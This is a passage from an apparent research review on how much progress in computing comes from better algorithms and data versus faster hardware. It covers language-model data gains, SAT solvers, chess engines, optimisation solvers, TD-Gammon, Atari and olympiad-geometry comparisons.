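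At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found a gain of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from model recipes. The table converts these gains into yearly rates and halving times, and their joint rate of 1.57 times a year into a total.

| Source of the gain | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Rate per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Better model recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 38 months |
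| Both, from the joint rate | about 15 | 1.57 | 18 months |

Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from models (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain and models for 34%. Byrnes's rough split of the saving between GPT-2 and nanochat also attributes more to data, though by a smaller margin.

### Do the two gains combine?

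At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, Patel and Han fitted the scores with a simple sum:

score = baseline + effect of the recipe + effect of the text

This accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores. They conclude that the gains from better data and better algorithms are mostly independent, so a better algorithm doesn't need a particular text dataset to be useful.

The remaining 12% of the variance includes both noise and any interaction between recipe and text. If the explained variance divides roughly in proportion to the squares of the logarithmic gains, text accounts for about 69% of the total and recipes for only 19%. In that case, the interaction could be small compared with the total but still sizeable compared with the effect of the recipes.

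The joint rate is another reason for caution. If the gains were independent and each tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points, the total gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. But the joint rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times over six years. A curve that gets steeper with compute would narrow this gap, but only a very sharp steepening would close it. Noise, differences in fitting or a real overlap between the gains could also explain part of the gap. The joint rate is the safer figure for total progress, since multiplying separately measured gains also overstated the total in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

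Even the joint rate is well below Ho and colleagues' figure of about threefold a year, which would compound to more than 700-fold over six years. Part of the difference is that GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the largest single gain. The experiment also compares recipes at the same small budgets, so it excludes any advantage that appears only as budgets grow.

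Patel and Han adjusted only the learning rate for their combinations, and other training settings could favour some recipes or collections over others. They also acknowledge that their tests favour clean prose, which modern filters are designed to select. This is the same concern as Beren's Flynn effect, so the 12.0 is best understood as a gain on school-style questions.

### Data gains at larger scale

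The experiment's largest training run used less than a millionth of the compute of the largest commercial runs. Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models. Junk text takes up capacity that a small model needs for learning from useful text, while a large model has room for both.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between about 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections.

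For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text beat all five after enough training. The larger models even learned from documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled. Shuffling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" near "Paris", which can help the model learn that they are related.

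This supports the direction of Patel and Han's suggestion, but the change would take a very large amount of compute for a collection the size of the web. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to be important when compute is limited, so the gain from careful data selection may shrink with scale but remain at current amounts of compute.

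The quantity of text matters more in larger training runs. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10¹⁹ FLOP run uses about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains, so a newer collection's greater size would give it little advantage. At 10²¹ FLOP, the same ratio calls for about 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes through OpenWebText, and repeated text becomes less useful after about four passes. The older collection would then fall behind partly because it is too small. Very strict filtering can also leave so little text that a developer has to repeat it. Patel and Han add that companies often train models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run, which increases the need for new text.

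It is therefore unclear whether the factor of 12 would rise or fall at frontier budgets. Synthetic data adds to the uncertainty because companies use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test whether it can enlarge a training dataset without making models worse.

### Changes that make large runs possible

The 3.7 figure for model recipes probably also changes with scale. Patel and Han argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, rather than because it reached the same score with less compute. Beren's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) makes the same argument in more detail, which balances his earlier emphasis on data.

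QK normalisation is a good example. A Transformer scores how much each earlier token matters by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials, so a token that scores 2 higher than another gets about 7 times the weight, and one that scores 20 higher gets about 500 million times the weight. Larger models add up more products, so the scores can spread further apart. Nearly all the weight may then go to one token, and the calculations may exceed the range of numbers the chip can represent, which makes training unstable. QK normalisation prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them. According to Beren, it has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones.

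Other changes save memory or calculation. Grouped-query attention reduces how much stored information a model must read to produce each token. Beren credits this and similar methods with extending the text a model can handle at once from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Mixture of experts saves calculation, and the largest models that use it have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest dense models.

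An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would measure a gain of about 1 from QK normalisation. If a run at 10²⁵ FLOP failed without it, the gain there would be undefined. In practice, engineers would probably look for a workaround, such as a lower learning rate, and the gain would be the extra compute the workaround requires. Beren thinks most bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and grow with scale, rather than stopping progress suddenly. In either case, 3.7 could greatly understate what the newer recipes contribute to a frontier model.

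### Old methods with new text

These results affect how to read Wentworth's comparison, in which the old method gets modern data as well as modern compute. Suppose a model trained with GPT-2's recipe on UltraFineWeb comes close to OLMo-2. By Patel and Han's figures, the text has already given the old recipe a 12-fold gain, and the newer recipe is ahead by a factor of about 3.7, or less if the gains overlap. The close result would show that this particular change of recipe mattered little at that scale, but it wouldn't show that there had been little progress overall, because much of the progress came from better training text.

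A strict reading of Wentworth's rule would exclude UltraFineWeb, since a trained classifier chose its pages. Training the old method separately on UltraFineWeb and on a large sample of the modern web filtered only with techniques known at the time would separate the benefit of a larger internet from the benefit of better selection.

The factor of 12 also may not hold for much older methods. Patel and Han tested only Transformers, so they didn't measure how much an LSTM or a table of word-sequence counts would gain from the same text. A count table might benefit more from additional text than from cleaner text, because it can use a long phrase only if that phrase appeared in its training text.

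## Running old programs on new computers

Nobody has trained a language model from 2000 at today's scale, so Wentworth's table has no entry for that combination. Logic puzzles, chess and industrial planning are easier to study because many old programs for them still run, and most need no training data. Researchers can therefore change the program and the computer separately.

### Logic puzzles on machines from 1999 and 2019

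The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible choices, so a solver must rule out most of them without trying each one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a 3 GHz Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many it solved.

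| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Any of the three old solvers** | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Any of the three new solvers** | 124 | 198 |

The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 problems, while the best old solver on the new machine solved 93. The two sides tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one of their three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

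In the early 1990s, the main solvers set a variable, followed the forced consequences, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also identify which choices caused the contradiction and add a rule that forbids that combination, so they don't repeat it elsewhere in the search. Grasp already did this in 1996. The newer solvers in the table mostly add refinements, such as simplifying the formula before and during the search, discarding learned rules that are no longer useful, restarting often, and choosing the next variable better.

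Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in each style, without hardware tricks. Knuth's plain backtracking program solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so it gained nothing from twenty years of hardware progress. His program that learns from contradictions solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Simplifying the formula first raised the backtracking program's score from 4 to 45 on the new machine but lowered it from 6 to 4 on the old one, so simplification would have looked harmful in tests on the old machine alone.

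The choice of problems limits what we can learn from the totals. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were hard for new solvers but that old ones could still solve. They rejected one early collection because Glucose solved almost every problem in it in under a second, and rejected recent competition problems because some were too large for the old machine. They used problems from competitions in 2009 and 2012. New solvers on the new machine solve nearly all of these, so the test can't measure any further advantage they might have.

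Fichte and colleagues limited each solver to 512 MB of memory, a normal amount for a PC around 2002, although the new machine had 128 GB. Raising the limit to 1 GB made very little difference to the solvers they checked, but the problems were already small enough for the old machine. They also ran every solver on a single processor core. Both restrictions kept the new machine from using all its hardware. Better compilers gave neither side an advantage, because both machines used modern ones.

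MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a yearly contest, and is the best solver on the new machine. On the old machine, it solves 29 fewer problems than Glucose and only four more than Grasp, which is 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect MapleSat19's developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

The table also shows why it is hard to say what share of the progress came from algorithms. The best single solver went from 73 problems on the old machine to 195 on the new one, a gain of 122. The credit depends on which upgrade comes first:

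| Order of upgrades | Gain from machine | Gain from solver | Solver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, then solver | 20 | 102 | 84% |
| Solver, then machine | 89 | 33 | 27% |

Upgrading both the machine and the solver adds 122 solved problems. The new machine alone adds 20 and the new solver alone adds 33, so the remaining 69 require both upgrades.

### Chess ratings and an engine from the 1990s

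Chess programs, or engines, have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is d points ahead should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Elo is already a kind of logarithmic scale, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal factors.

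In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke matched Rebel 6, a strong engine of the mid-1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same computer. Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then ran 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a rented server. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it 941 Elo points behind, give or take 63.

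Stockfish 13 has a rating of about 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel's rating on the modern machine is about 2,689. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996, so it gained 274 points from hardware that let it examine roughly 190 times as many positions per move. That is 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine. Hippke attributes the other 77% to algorithms.

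The same calculation gives a different answer over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, gained 189 points when run on a 2021 machine that was eight times faster. That is half of the 379-point gap between it and Stockfish 13 on a list that rates many engines against one another. Stockfish's developers measured a gap of 631 points by playing versions of Stockfish against each other, a method that tends to exaggerate differences. By that figure, hardware accounts for 30% of the gap.

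### Why the share changes with the time gap

With the 379-point figure, the combined gain from chess engines and their machines is about 47 points a year over the eight-year period and 49 a year over the 25-year one. The total gain is 3.2 times as large over the longer period, but the old engine gains only 45% more from faster hardware. Hardware's share of the total therefore falls from 50% to 23%, and the share left for algorithms rises, even if algorithms improved at the same pace throughout.

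Hardware contributes less over time because each doubling of speed tends to add fewer points than the last. Hippke measured this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) by playing Stockfish 8, from 2016, against copies of itself with half the thinking time. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by 14 points, while the twelfth, to about 4,300 positions, lowered it by 335. The results for individual halvings are noisy, but the losses clearly tend to grow as the number of positions falls.

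Combining these results with Stockfish 8's speed on old processors gives an approximate rating for each machine, at 22.5 seconds per move:

| Processor | Positions per second | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 2,550 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2,980 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 3,250 |
| Athlon 64 X2, 2.4 GHz (mid-2000s) | 777,000 | 3,302 |

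A sixfold speed-up adds about 430 points between the 386 and the Pentium, but about 50 between the Pentium III and the Athlon.

Assuming a constant gain per doubling can therefore mislead. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which estimated what a hardware doubling was worth in chess and credited software with the rest of the improvement. Across several fields, Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. By a common rule of thumb in computer chess, 70 points per doubling, Rebel should have gained about 530 points from its faster machine. That is nearly twice what Hippke measured, so the rule would give software too little credit.

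Two comparisons are not enough to establish how quickly the share changes. They use different engines, and Rebel's programmer wrote it for a far slower machine, so it may make poor use of the extra speed. The Stockfish games lasted at most 30 seconds, and extra speed may help more in fast games. The percentages also depend on upgrading the machine first, as they did for SAT.

### Modern chess engines on old machines

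Hippke's data allow a rough estimate for the new engine on the old machine, with Stockfish 8 on the 75 MHz Pentium standing in for Stockfish 13 on the 90 MHz one:

| | Mid-1990s PC | Modern PC |
|---|---|---|
| **Rebel 6** | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| **Stockfish** | about 2,980 (version 8) | 3,630 (version 13) |

The new engine on the old machine is about 290 points stronger than the old engine on the new machine. The new engine accounts for about 565 of the 1,215 points gained, or 46%, if the engine is upgraded first, and 77% if the machine is upgraded first. The 46% is probably too low because Stockfish 13 is stronger than Stockfish 8. It is also uncertain because the ratings come from different lists and time limits.

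In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. After measuring Stockfish's speed on old processors more directly, Hippke revised the date for a desktop PC to about 1997. Engines of the time reached that level on ordinary PCs only around 2006, so better algorithms made up for about ten years of hardware progress. The estimate assumes more memory than the old machines could have had, but memory has little effect on Stockfish's rating.

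The gap shrinks on even slower machines, where no engine can examine many positions. The ranking of engines can also change. In *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, a 2020 chess-forum discussion, lkaufman claimed that Komodo overtakes Stockfish when both look fewer than about ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old PC.

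These tests also leave out the compute that developers use before a game begins. Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, so part of its advantage over Rebel comes from training on modern machines. A 1990s programmer who received the finished program would benefit from that training without having to run it.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asked whether "how much more" compute an old engine needs to match a new one is similar to "how much less" the new one needs to match the old. In Hippke's results, the two are similar for Stockfish 3 and 13. Stockfish 3 needs 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 needs about 27 times less to match Stockfish 3, although the 27 comes from only ten games.

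Stockfish 13 can match Rebel while examining 800 times fewer positions, but Rebel would need far more than 800 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling of compute when it ran on a faster machine. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times as much compute, to close the remaining gap of 941 points. If returns diminish, it would need even more, and might never catch up.

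### Planning problems that old solvers cannot finish

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when the costs and limits are weighted sums, as in blending fuels. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. This makes the problem much harder, and solvers have to search through a tree of cases.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, it used the fastest solver of each generation. It measured the speedup from hardware separately by running the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine.

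| Problem type | Speed-up from software | Speed-up from hardware | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | about 20 | about 180 |
| Mixed-integer | 50 | about 20 | about 1,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42% of the speed-up here in linear programming and 57% in mixed-integer programming, and hardware accounts for the rest. The order of the upgrades doesn't affect these shares, as long as the software speed-up is the same on both machines.

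That condition probably doesn't hold. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the software gain needs hardware that a PC of 2001 didn't have. Individual problems also differed widely from the averages. Koch and colleagues timed nine mixed-integer problems with the old solvers on the Pentium III and the new ones on the modern machine, and the combined speed-up ranged from 33 to almost 44,000. In the most extreme example, the new solver had to examine only one case, compared with 28,354 for the old solver.

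The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average (the geometric mean) to solve those 149. Including them in the speed-up requires a made-up time for each failure, and the result can be almost anything:

| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | Failure counts as 10 times the limit | Failure counts as 100 times the limit |
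|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Koch and colleagues therefore report the figure of 50 and the unsolved problems separately. With more computing time, the old solvers would probably still fail on most of these problems. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so allowing twelve times as long added few solutions. In linear programming, by contrast, the old solvers could eventually finish nearly all the test problems, given enough memory, so it is roughly true there that old methods would catch up with enough compute.

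Some of the choices favour the new solvers. Their developers had tuned them on the public collections that supplied the test problems, and Koch and colleagues left out problems that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours. On the other hand, people tend to write down planning problems that current solvers can handle, so the collections contain few of the kinds that solvers still can't solve.

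Koch and colleagues also decline to divide the software gain among individual ideas. One simplification may remove some variables and so allow another to remove more, making their combined gain larger than the sum of their separate gains. In other cases, switching off one component makes it look less useful than it is, because the others make up for part of the loss.

### TD-Gammon with modern training

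TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, is a better test for machine learning because it learned its strategy. A small neural network estimated each player's chances of winning from the board position. As the program played against itself, it adjusted each estimate towards the one it made a move later, and the final estimate towards the actual result.

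*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, describes an early version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon that had 80 hidden units and trained on 300,000 games. It lost to top human players by only 13 points over 51 games. Training took several months of computer time.

It is partly true that this method does well with modern compute. Hilton's open-source program *backgammon* used a close variant with larger networks. The largest, with five layers of 400 units, did not look ahead and won 42 to 43% of its games against GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program. A network with a single layer of 40 units, similar to one of Tesauro's, was not far behind, winning roughly 42% of its games against the largest network near the end of the larger one's training.

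In *PureTD*, Strehl (2026) trained a network with 563,000 parameters on about 250 million games, over 800 times as many as the early TD-Gammon, but training took only 70 hours on one workstation. Without looking ahead, the network beats GNU Backgammon even when that program looks one turn ahead, and it chooses its moves at least 3.5 times as fast.

Neither experiment reran the 1992 program. Strehl kept the central idea of learning from self-play, but replaced the formula for each unit's output, updated the network after batches of 1,000 games, and used Adam, an optimiser from 2015. Later in training, each update averaged over all 21 possible dice rolls, whereas TD-Gammon used only the roll that came up. Strehl also enlarged the network in stages, using a technique from 2016. Under Wentworth's rule this is a hybrid, so it shows that learning from self-play could achieve much more than it had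 in 1992, but not how well the original method would have done with modern computing power.

Other recent attempts suggest that the details matter. The developers of three strong new programs, Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN, all tried self-play first and reported that it levelled off well below their final results. They then switched to learning from GNU Backgammon's evaluations. Raccoon's network was much slower to run than GNU Backgammon's, so its plateau was probably not caused by a network that was too small. The developers may have stopped self-play too soon, since Strehl's models improved after long apparent stalls. Running Tesauro's original recipe for 250 million games would help separate the effect of compute from that of the newer training methods.

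### What carries over to learning systems

A single percentage for algorithms makes sense only if a better machine helps every program equally. In the SAT experiment, the new machine let Grasp solve three more problems and MapleSat19 solve 118 more. Dividing the credit by Shapley values, which is one reasonable convention, gives the solver 55%, but a forecaster can't use that figure to predict what would happen if only the machines or only the programs improved.

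The interaction also occurs in language models, where the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with training compute. The size of the gains is harder to generalize from one area of computing to another. Ho and colleagues note that effective compute in other areas is often estimated to double every one to two years, but that some areas stagnate while others improve quickly. They cite Sherry and Thompson's survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which 30 to 43% had improved faster than hardware for problems of moderate size. Gains tended to be larger for larger problems.

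Classical chess engines and SAT solvers also use compute differently from language models. They use it to work on a particular position or formula, so a faster computer helps immediately. A language model's developer uses much of it for training, before anyone asks the model a question. Chess also has exact rules, and a computer can quickly check a SAT solution, while a language model must learn from text what a good answer looks like.

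There is also a selection bias, because this method works only in fields where early programs could already do the task to some extent. Christiano chose chess for its long history and clear measure of performance, while acknowledging that it wasn't the most relevant field for future AI. Rebel plays complete games and gets a rating, but no program from 2000 could write a passable essay on a topic of the user's choice, so there is no old score to measure improvement against.

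In backgammon, self-play produces as many new games as the computer has time for, and the rules determine who won each one. A faster computer therefore gives TD-Gammon's method more training data as well as more compute. Most learning problems lack this advantage. An old language model on the same computer, for example, would still need somebody to collect the text.

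## Matching deep-learning results in games, geometry and tables with earlier methods

Few old AI programs are as easy to rerun as chess engines and SAT solvers. More often, researchers build a new version of an older kind of method and compare it with a published deep-learning result. A fair comparison of this sort meets five conditions:

- Both methods do the same task with the same information, and the researchers score them in the same way.
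- Both methods get the same amount of tuning.
- The comparison counts the compute that each method uses, including training.
- The older method borrows no insight from the newer work.
- Nobody adjusted the older method to the test problems after seeing them.

Borrowing insight from later work matters most for Wentworth's question, which allows the old method to use only what people knew at the time. A comparison that breaks this condition may still show which part of the newer method produced its results.

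### Atari games with a linear method

DQN, DeepMind's game-playing network, learned Atari games from screen images and reached at least 75% of a human player's score in 29 of 49 games. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tried to match it with a linear method. Their program estimates the value of a move by checking the screen for a fixed list of features and adding up a weight for each one present. It learns the weights, but the features are the same for every game.

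Liang and colleagues built the features in three steps. They started with pairs of colours a given distance apart anywhere on the screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. They then added pairs that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which lets the program detect movement. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, as a rough way to find objects. The table shows average scores after the same amount of training. The Pong score is the margin of victory, which can't exceed 21.

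| Features | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour pairs | 10.9 | 7.1 | 505 |
| With movement | 18.9 | 15.0 | 583 |
| With movement and blobs | 20.1 | 46.7 | 723 |

Not every game improved. In Asterix, blobs cut the score by half, perhaps because they merged separate objects.

DeepMind had published one training run per game. Liang and colleagues ran 24 per game, each with DQN's budget of 200 million frames. Their middle run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games and their best run in 32. The middle run reached 75% of the human score in only 20 games. Using the best of 24 runs favors their method, but DeepMind's reporting favored DQN, because DeepMind tested it every four million frames and reported the best version, while Liang and colleagues reported the final one. They judge their method competitive but probably slightly worse overall, which seems fair.

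The linear program also needed much less computing power. On an ordinary processor, it handled 280 to 1,500 frames a second, while DQN handled about 20. At those speeds, 200 million frames take the linear program between a day and a half and eight days, and take DQN nearly four months. A graphics chip raised DQN's speed to about 330 frames a second, enough to finish the run in a week.

The comparison does well on task and compute, and reasonably well on tuning, although Liang and colleagues chose their settings using nine of the 49 games. It fails on borrowed insight, because each of the three steps imitates part of the design of DQN's network, which detects patterns anywhere on the screen, takes the last four frames as input, and uses small filters that suit small objects. Nobody had written these features before DQN, although it would have been possible. The result suggests that much of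 DQN's success came from the general kind of feature it used, rather than from learning special features for each game.

Search methods can also play these games, but they usually change the task. The planner in *Classical Planning with Simulators* tries out moves in a simulator, which returns the resulting state and reward, before it chooses one. DQN has to choose a move without first trying it in a simulator.

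A run on TASVideos, a site for computer-assisted video-game records, goes further with a brute-force search of Arkanoid, a Breakout-style game for the Nintendo NES, that took about a year on six processor cores. The resulting run finishes the game in 11 minutes and 12.57 seconds. The controller's eight buttons allow 256 inputs per frame, so at 60 frames a second there are more than 10^96,000 possible input sequences of that length. The run's author made the search feasible by considering only certain decision points and their outcomes. This is an impressive use of an old idea, but it produced a recording of only one playthrough. The author had also already copied the game's workings into a simulator, whereas DQN had to learn how to play from the screen.

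### Olympiad geometry without a neural network

In January 2024, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules until it finds no new facts. If it hasn't proved the theorem by then, a language model trained on 100 million synthetic examples generates an extra point to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again. DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for Wu's method.

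Wu's method is an algebraic procedure for proving geometry theorems that Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It gives each point coordinates and turns each geometric statement into a polynomial equation. For example, lines with directions (a, b) and (c, d) are perpendicular when ac + bd = 0. The computer then eliminates the variables one by one. If the polynomial for the conclusion reduces to zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

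In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's method with existing software and solved 15 of the 30 problems, although the software couldn't express four of the 30. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15. On the problems that Wu's method failed to solve, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

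Sinha and colleagues solved 21 problems by running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without the language model. IMO bronze medallists would average 19.3 on these problems, silver medallists 22.9 and gold medallists 25.9. The combination is only partly classic, although Sinha and colleagues call it that. The engine builds on a rule-based prover from 2000, but its rules for chasing angles, ratios and distances came with AlphaGeometry. Without anything from AlphaGeometry, Wu's method solved 15, which is about the average for all contestants.

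Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger result in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, keeps AlphaGeometry's general procedure but replaces the language model with simple rules for choosing extra points. It looks for points with special properties, such as a point where three or more existing lines and circles meet, or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It finds these by calculating coordinates, picks one at random, and repeats this for six rounds before running the engine again. HAGeo makes up to 4,096 such attempts per problem.

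| System | Neural network? | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as DeepMind reported it | No | 10 |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | No | 15 |
| DeepMind's own hand-written rules for extra points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random extra points | No | 25 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

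AlphaGeometry's score is 24 here rather than 25 because Duan and colleagues found that one of its proofs assumed without justification that three points lie on a line.

The most surprising result is that adding random extra points matches AlphaGeometry without any guidance. This is probably because Duan and colleagues also rewrote the deduction engine. Its average time on these problems fell from 42.8 seconds to 1.75, so the system had time to try thousands of poor guesses. HAGeo ran on a 64-core machine with a limit of an hour and a half for the whole set, and needed no graphics chip.

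Because the test had only 30 problems, all well known, Duan and colleagues could have fitted HAGeo's rules to it, even unintentionally. They therefore collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of these, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%, or 70% with four times as many attempts. Among the 65 hardest problems, AlphaGeometry solved two and HAGeo, with the extra attempts, nine. HAGeo also solved geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads within 20 seconds each. These results are good evidence that the rules weren't just fitted to the 30 problems, although Duan and colleagues assembled the larger collection themselves and limited AlphaGeometry's search to stay within their time limit. They didn't try AlphaGeometry's language model with their faster engine, so the comparison doesn't show how much a language model could add to it.

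HAGeo also relies heavily on AlphaGeometry. Programs for proving geometry theorems go back to 1959, and students have long looked for the special points that HAGeo favours, but AlphaGeometry provided the test, the combined engine and the evidence that repeatedly adding points could reach medal level. HAGeo shows that this approach didn't need a neural network, but not that researchers would have reached the same level by 2024 without AlphaGeometry.

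Neural systems have also improved. According to Duan and colleagues, DeepMind's next version, AlphaGeometry2, solves all 30 problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) gives its success rate on all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 as 84%, up from 54% for the original. HAGeo has no published score on this wider set, which includes problems left out of the 30.

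### Word vectors, recommendations and weak baselines

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one. If they run the baseline badly, the new method looks like a bigger advance than it is. DeepMind's figure of 10 for Wu's method was a weak baseline. The earlier linear Atari players that DeepMind compared with DQN were also weak baselines, because they had trained on far less data.

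This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies by a standard deviation of one point depending on the settings. A researcher tries 100 settings for the new method and reports the best score, which will be about 2.5 points above average. The researcher then runs the old method once, with its default settings, and gets an average score. The new method will seem about 2.5 points better.

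Word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, are a well-known example. Google's word2vec, from 2013, uses a small neural network to give similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. An older approach counts how often words occur near each other and compresses the table of counts into vectors. Early comparisons favoured word2vec. In 2015 the computational linguists Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan found that much of its advantage came from design choices that could also improve the older approach. One such choice is to raise the count of each neighbouring word to the power 0.75, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another is treated as only 1,000 times as common. When they tuned both approaches on the same text, most of the differences were small, and neither approach was better overall.

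Count tables, the older method, caught up with word2vec only after researchers borrowed these choices from it. The case also provides little evidence about deep learning, because word2vec's network has only one hidden layer.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, are a clearer example of older methods that needed no such help. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of these often did worse than simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear one. The older methods were already available and needed little computation. The neural papers had reported progress largely because they compared their methods with poorly tuned versions of the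 older ones or left the older ones out.

The same bias can favour an old method. Someone defending the method can tune it for months against a fixed neural result or report the best of many runs, as in the comparison with Liang and colleagues' best run.

### Standard optimisers against AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, uses language models to write programs and improve them over many rounds. DeepMind demonstrated it partly on packing problems, such as fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) gave three types of these problems to general-purpose optimisation software.

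The user of such software writes down what counts as a solution, and the solver does the rest. To pack circles with centres (x, y) and radii r, for example, the main condition is that no two circles i and j overlap:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

The solver divides the possible arrangements into parts. For each part, it solves an easier problem that gives a limit on how good any arrangement in that part could be. It discards the part if the best arrangement found so far is better than that limit.

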